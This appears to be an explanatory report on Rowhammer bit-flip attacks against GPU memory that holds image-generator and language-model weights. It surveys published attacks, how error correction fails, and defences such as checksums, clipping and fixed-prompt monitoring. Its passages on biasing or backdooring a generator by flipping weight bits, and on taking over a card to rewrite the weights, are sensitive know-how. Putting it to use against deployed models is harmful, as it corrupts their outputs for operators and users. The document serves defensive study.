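The attacker has to run a program on the machine that holds the generator's weights. In the attacks on graphics cards so far, sending prompts isn't enough, because the attacker has to access memory rows close to the victim's. This is possible when a cloud provider lets several customers take turns on one card. On someone's own computer, a malicious download could hammer the memory, but such a program usually has simpler ways to do harm.

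The attacker also has to flip bits in useful places. Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, their positions differ from chip to chip, and each generally flips in only one direction. After finding some weak cells, the attacker still has to get the victim's weights stored in them.

How much an attacker must know about the model depends on the goal. An attacker needs a copy of the weights to find the most harmful one, but Chen and colleagues needed only a model's structure to attack its compiled code. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues showed in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) that the structure can also be enough to attack the stored numbers of a compressed network.

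Compressed networks keep a few small groups of numbers at high precision, where one flip can cause a much larger change than elsewhere. Abumandour and colleagues targeted those groups with an attack that could use a flip in any of their bits. They tested ten networks, four of them language models. In simulations with ideal placement of the flips, for each network, at least 81.5% of runs ended at chance accuracy, and the successful runs took a median of at most 24 flips.

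They also calculated how much an attacker gains by accepting any bit in the target groups instead of needing one exact bit. In memory with one weak bit in 100 million, the chance of being able to flip one exact bit was 0.26%. The chance of being able to flip at least one bit in the target groups was at least 94.8% for each of six classifiers.

Biasing a generator's pictures is harder than ruining them. In a generator with 16-bit floating-point weights, an attacker who only wants static can flip the highest exponent bit in almost any of its hundreds of millions of weights. A chosen bias probably takes tens or hundreds of specific flips, and each of those bits has to be stored in a memory cell that flips in the right direction.

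Finally, error correction must be off, or the attacker must cause more flips than it can handle.

### Flips in graphics memory

Most image generators run on graphics cards. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first Rowhammer flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card with GDDR6 memory. They found eight bits they could flip across four banks, which are sections of the memory that operate separately.

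They then attacked five image classifiers with float16 weights, on a shared card with error correction off. They used four of the weak bits and made 50 attempts on each model, moving the model in memory so that the flip hit a different weight each time. This took about 30 minutes per model. Two of the weak bits lined up with the highest exponent bit of a weight, and the worst of those flips in each model cut its accuracy to 0.12% or less. The other two lined up with fraction bits and had almost no effect.

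Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with an image generator. A memory cell flips in the same way whatever its bit represents, so the physical method of flipping bits should work there too.

NVIDIA confirmed the problem and recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC), as TechRepublic reported in *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. This was good advice at the time, because ECC could repair all eight flips the researchers had found.

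Stronger attacks followed in 2026, including *GPUBreach* and GDDRHammer. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) made the largest jump, finding thousands of times as many weak bits on the same type of card. The last column below follows from the number of bits in a gigabyte.

| Attack on an RTX A6000 | Flips per gigabyte | Roughly one bit in |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | 537 million |
| GPUBreach | 45 | 191 million |
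| GDDRHammer | 758 | 11 million |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | 75,000 |

Stable Diffusion's denoiser has about 866 million highest exponent bits. If the whole card is as weak as the four banks the researchers tested, GPUHammer could reach one or two of those bits for a given position of the model in memory. GPUThor could reach about 11,500. Some of these cells would flip in the wrong direction, but an attacker who wanted the model to output static would still have thousands of bits to choose from.

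An attacker who needs to flip one specific bit has about a 1 in 75,000 chance that it lies on a weak memory cell, and has to keep moving the model in memory until it does. Getting 50 specific bits onto weak cells at once is far harder.

The results come from a narrow range of hardware. GPUThor caused flips on four workstation cards of the same generation, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. It caused none on several other cards, including the A10 and L4, which are data-centre cards with GDDR6 memory, and the A30, which uses a different type of memory called HBM. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues had found none on an A100, which also uses HBM. GDDR6 looked much safer before GPUThor, so the cards that showed no flips may be safe, or they may need a different pattern of accesses.

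#### Taking over the machine

The flips also threaten generators when they hit data other than the weights. The attack in *GPUBreach* corrupts the tables that determine which program may use which part of the card's memory, so the attacker can then read and write all of that memory.

An attacker with that much access could copy a private model's weights, fine-tune the copy to have a chosen bias and write the changed weights back, without having to search for which bits to flip. Nobody seems to have tried this on an image generator, but it would avoid the limits of flipping only a few bits. GPUThor cut the time for such a takeover on an A6000 with ECC off from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

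### What error correction can and can't repair

ECC stores extra check bits with each small group of data bits, called a word. Only some combinations of data and check bits are valid, and in the standard scheme any two valid combinations differ in at least four bits.

One flip leaves a word one bit away from the correct combination and at least three bits away from any other valid one, so the hardware can restore it. Two flips can leave the word two bits away from both the correct combination and a wrong one, so the hardware can detect the error but can't determine which combination to restore. Three flips can leave the word one bit away from a wrong combination, and the hardware then flips a fourth bit, producing that wrong combination.

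| Flips in one word | What the hardware does | Likely result for a generator |
|---|---|---|
| one | repairs the word | none |
| two | detects the error and stops the programs | no picture until the card restarts |
| three | may "repair" the word wrongly | corrupted weights without a warning |

Lin and colleagues saw all three outcomes on an A6000 with ECC on. In the triple flip they found, the card reported a successful correction but changed a fourth bit.

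NVIDIA keeps its exact design secret, but Lin and colleagues infer from the pattern of errors that eight check bits protect each 16 bytes (128 bits) of data. Eight check bits can guarantee catching every double flip in at most 120 data bits, so either the layout differs slightly or the card misses some double flips.

Two flips defeat the repair only if they fall in the same word. If n weak bits are scattered at random over W words, the expected number of words with two weak bits is about:

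n² / 2W

A bank of the A6000 has about 8.4 million 16-byte words. GPUThor found an average of 14,311 weak bits per bank, for which the formula predicts about 12 pairs, and it reports an average of 13. GPUHammer found only two weak bits per bank, which would give one pair in about four million banks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of weak bits, so ECC protected almost completely against GPUHammer but not against GPUThor.

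With ECC on, hammering four banks of the A6000 produced 94 detected errors and one silent corruption. The card crashed about once an hour. The researchers estimate that a cloud machine under this attack would be out of service for about 5.5 hours a day.

A detected error causes an image generator to lose pictures rather than produce wrong ones. Programs can keep using the bad data for about 10 milliseconds before the card stops them, but a large diffusion model would rarely finish a picture in that time.

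In their video study, Coalson and colleagues flipped two bits in each corrupted weight. ECC would normally detect a double flip and stop the program, so their finding that 28% of videos visibly changed applies to faults that ECC misses. Such faults should be rare on a card with working ECC.

#### Who has ECC switched on

*GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The GPUThor researchers rented the other three types of card from a provider that gave them no way to turn ECC on.

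Newer cards are better protected. Lin and colleagues explain on the GPUHammer website that the H100 and RTX 5090 have error correction inside the memory chips, which probably hides single flips. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell cards turn this correction on automatically if they have it. Several flips in the same memory word could still get past it.

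NVIDIA updated its advice after GPUThor, in a notice dated 21 August 2026 (The Next Web, *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, 2026). OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers, passed on NVIDIA's advice to its members to keep ECC on but not rely on it alone.

NVIDIA also recommends the IOMMU, which limits the parts of the computer's main memory that a graphics card can reach. This blocks most of the known ways to get from the card to the rest of the machine. However, Lin and colleagues used their one silent corruption to take over a computer with both ECC and the IOMMU on, after four days of preparation.

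### How likely is an attack?

*From Token Changes to Task Failures* describes a weakness in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. vLLM keeps some intermediate results in graphics memory so that many requests can share them, and one bit flip there can affect every request that reads them. The researchers reported this to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026, but the maintainers declined the report because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

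They had good reasons for doubt. The attack needs GDDR6 memory, untrusted customers on the same card and flips that go undetected. The report's experiments injected the flips in software, and nobody has shown how to place a physical flip in a long-lived block of shared results. The attacker can't choose which answers go wrong or what the wrong answers contain. The researchers now put the severity at 5.3 on a common ten-point scale, up from 1.8 in their original report.

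On the other hand, all the conditions hold for the A6000 and A4000 cards that cloud providers have offered with ECC off. The maintainers also received the report four months before NVIDIA's notice about GPUThor. They might judge the report differently now, although GPUThor doesn't solve the problem of placing the flip.

Their decision was about temporary data, and a generator's weights are an easier target. Weights stay in memory for as long as the model is loaded, often take up gigabytes, and affect every picture. Researchers have physically flipped bits in the weights of other models, but they have not done the same to long-lived shared results.

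Large commercial image services are still probably poor targets. They are likely to use data-centre cards, on which researchers have reported no flips, and many don't share their cards with strangers. A small service that rents time on a shared workstation card with ECC off is much more exposed. The Next Web reported that the GPUThor researchers planned to publish their code on 15 November 2026, which could allow people with less expertise to try the attack.

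An attacker would also need a reason to flip bits. Someone who wants to embarrass a company with strange pictures can often get them through prompts alone. Altering pictures that will become training data might justify more effort, but that attacker has to control the content, and a random flip gives very little control.

#### Random faults in service

Random faults can happen without an attacker, so they could affect any service. But operators of image generators don't seem to have published how often bits flip in their stored weights. Without that rate, nobody can use the 28% from the video study to estimate how many videos would be damaged per month.

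NVIDIA's cards count the errors that ECC corrects, so an operator with thousands of cards could add up the counts to estimate how often bits flip in memory. Cards with ECC off, where a single flip would reach the pictures, keep no such count. The count also leaves out errors in the arithmetic, because memory ECC checks only stored data.

### Protecting the weights, the code and the arithmetic

No single protection covers every kind of flip. DRIFT, which Wen and colleagues designed for arithmetic errors, seems to be the only one with a published test on image generators.

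| Protection | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | 6.25% of memory and some speed | some multiple flips, errors in the arithmetic |
| no sharing of cards with strangers | higher rent | random faults |
| checksums of loaded weights | an extra reading of the weights per check | code flips, errors in the arithmetic |
| guarding the highest exponent bit | little, if all weights are small | smaller changes to a weight |
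| clipping extreme values | a little extra calculation | errors within the normal range |
| DRIFT's replacement of large errors | memory for earlier results | small errors, corrupted weights |
| checks on compiled code | extra checking while the program runs | weight flips, if it checks only code |

In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues measured a 3% to 10% slowdown from turning on ECC for machine-learning programs on an A6000. This is modest, given that ECC repairs almost all single flips, whether they come from an attacker or from cosmic rays. An operator can also watch the number of corrected errors, since a sudden rise may mean that someone is hammering the memory. The counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so the operator has to check it early.

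Customers on separate cards can't hammer each other's graphics memory. Some NVIDIA data-centre cards can divide their memory between customers in hardware, and Lin and colleagues expect this to stop their attack because customers would never share a memory bank. Neither arrangement helps if the generator's owner runs an untrusted program alongside it.

#### Checksums

A checksum is a short number that software calculates from a large block of data. If even one bit of the data changes, a well-designed checksum changes too. An operator can calculate a checksum from the saved model file, repeat the calculation on the weights in memory, and reload the model if the results differ.

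*From Token Changes to Task Failures* tests this idea using checksums on vLLM's shared results. The checksums caught all 120 injected flips, raised no false alarms and had a negligible effect on speed. They could miss a flip only if it occurred between a check and the next use of the data.

Checking the weights should also add little work for an image generator. The denoiser already reads all its weights at every step, so one check per 50-step picture would add about as much reading as one more step, or 2%. Checking once every hundred pictures would add about 0.02%. If a check failed, the operator would have to discard only the pictures made since the last successful check, which would help anyone planning to train another model on the output.

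The reference value has to come from an intact copy. If a bit flips while the model is loading and the software then calculates its reference from memory, later checks won't detect the error. An attacker who has taken over the machine could replace the reference value along with the weights.

#### The highest exponent bit and extreme values

Flips in the highest exponent bit cause most of the drop in quality, so guarding only that bit is attractive. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, this could add almost no overhead, because that bit is always 0 in the transformer weights that Gao and colleagues examined. Software could set it to 0 before using a weight, without storing a spare copy.

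A model with some larger weights would need another method. Storing two spare copies of the bit and taking a majority vote would add two bits to every 16-bit weight, or 12.5% more memory. That is twice the extra memory ECC needs, and it would protect only one of the sixteen bits.

Even a perfect guard on this bit would still let through many of the changes that users are least likely to notice. In the video study, more than half of the visible changes came from faults in other bits. The guard would probably prevent most of the static but few of the subtler changes, such as extra trees.

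With clipping, the software records the normal range of each layer's outputs and moves any value outside that range to the nearest limit. When Abumandour and colleagues tried this on six classifiers, their attack succeeded just as often as before, because 8-bit arithmetic already clips values to nearly the same range.

Clipping might help more in a generator that uses bfloat16, where a corrupted weight can produce a value around 10³⁷. But the clipped value is still wrong, and a corrupted weight in the denoiser would push it to the clipping limit again at every step. Someone would have to test whether the later steps can repair an error of that size.

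#### Borrowing values from an earlier step

A diffusion model does nearly the same calculation many times, and DRIFT uses this repetition to repair errors. When DRIFT finds a large error in an intermediate result, it substitutes the value from an earlier denoising step. The latent usually changes only a little from one step to the next, so the old value is a good approximation. This repair kept PixArt-alpha's CLIP score steady under heavy errors.

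The repair relies on the earlier value being correct, which is reasonable for a computational fault. But if a stored weight is corrupted, the earlier step probably had the same error, and copying the old value would copy the error. A generator would therefore also need ECC or checksums.

#### Compiled code

A checksum of the weights can't detect a bit flip in the program that uses them, such as the flip that made Chen and colleagues' digit generator produce only 1s and 9s.

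An operator can also run checksums on the program's instructions, but a flip could disable the checking routine, which is itself made of instructions. The *BITSHIELD* defence deals with flips in code, but it was evaluated on classifiers. Nobody seems to have used it to protect a compiled image generator.

Another way to catch code flips is to compare the model's answers with those of a second model. Abumandour and colleagues tried a defence of this kind, which flagged more than 96% of inputs after their attack but couldn't restore the correct answers. It would also be hard to use with image generators, because a small second generator would produce a different picture even when both models were intact, whereas a small classifier can often give the same category as a large one.

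Reloading both the program and the weights from intact files removes lasting flips in either. An operator who did this every night would limit the damage to one day's pictures, even without knowing that anything was wrong. Nightly reloading wouldn't stop an attacker who could hammer the same memory cells again afterward.

Better memory would make much of this less necessary. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error-correcting codes that can repair several flips, and memory chips that count how often a program accesses each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Both need new hardware, so they can't protect cards already in use.

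### Can the pictures reveal the damage?

A simple filter could catch static, but a skew is much harder to detect because every picture looks fine by itself. Suppose a generator normally draws men in half of its pictures of doctors, and a flip raises the share to 60%. If p₀ is the normal share and p₁ the new one, the number of pictures needed to detect the shift is about:

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

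The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, counting shifts in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. With shares of 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives 194 pictures. Detecting a shift to 90% would take about a dozen pictures, and detecting a shift to 52% would take about 4,900.

These numbers apply only if the operator already knows that the normal share is 50%. An operator who has to estimate that share from an intact copy of the generator needs about 388 pictures each from that copy and the one being tested to detect the shift to 60%.

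The operator also has to know what to count. Someone who monitors the gender of doctors won't notice that every kitchen has become white. Monitoring more attributes helps but causes more false alarms. With 20 attributes, keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5% raises the number of pictures needed from 194 to about 370.

The operator would do better to run this test on a separate set of pictures, generated from the same prompts each time, than on customers' pictures, because customers' requests vary. If a hospital orders 500 pictures of nurses, the mix of people changes even though the generator is fine.

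Damage from a bit flip can be hard to detect in a language model's output. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, most answers that a flip made wrong were coherent and in the required format, and they occurred on questions that the intact model sometimes got wrong anyway. The researchers conclude that operators should check the stored data instead of monitoring the answers.

#### Fixed prompts and fixed starting noise

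An operator can detect a change much sooner by fixing the starting noise as well as the prompt than by counting settings across many pictures. An intact generator with the same configuration should then make the same picture every time, so the operator can save a reference picture and compare later ones with it. If the reference shows a doctor in a ward and a later picture shows the doctor on a snowy street, that one picture is enough to reveal a change.

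Researchers already use this comparison to measure damage, but no one seems to have published a test of it as a routine check on a deployed generator.

The operator also has to keep everything else the same. Language models can give different answers when the software groups requests differently, because this slightly changes the rounding of the arithmetic. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, regrouping alone changed 11% of the answers to programming problems. With conditions fixed and no flip injected, repeated runs always gave identical answers. The operator of an image generator could likewise run the test prompts alone on the same card, and make new reference pictures after each software update.

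Unlike a checksum of the weights, this test can also detect flips in the code. It won't catch a computational fault that ended before the test began, or a flip that happens afterwards. If a service runs on 50 cards, each with its own copy of the model, testing one card reveals nothing about the other 49.

A changed test picture doesn't show what kind of damage has occurred. The change could be a harmless difference in the background or one example of a strong bias. This hardly matters for a routine check, because the operator can reload the model in either case and investigate the saved copy later.

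The test is weakest against a flip that affects only certain prompts. If a flip changes the pictures for a share q of all prompts, the chance that k randomly chosen test prompts will reveal it is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

An operator who runs 29 test prompts has a 95% chance of detecting a flip that affects one prompt in ten. For the same chance of detecting a backdoor that responds to one prompt in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 prompts. If the backdoor was in the weights, a checksum would detect it at the next check, whichever prompt triggers it.
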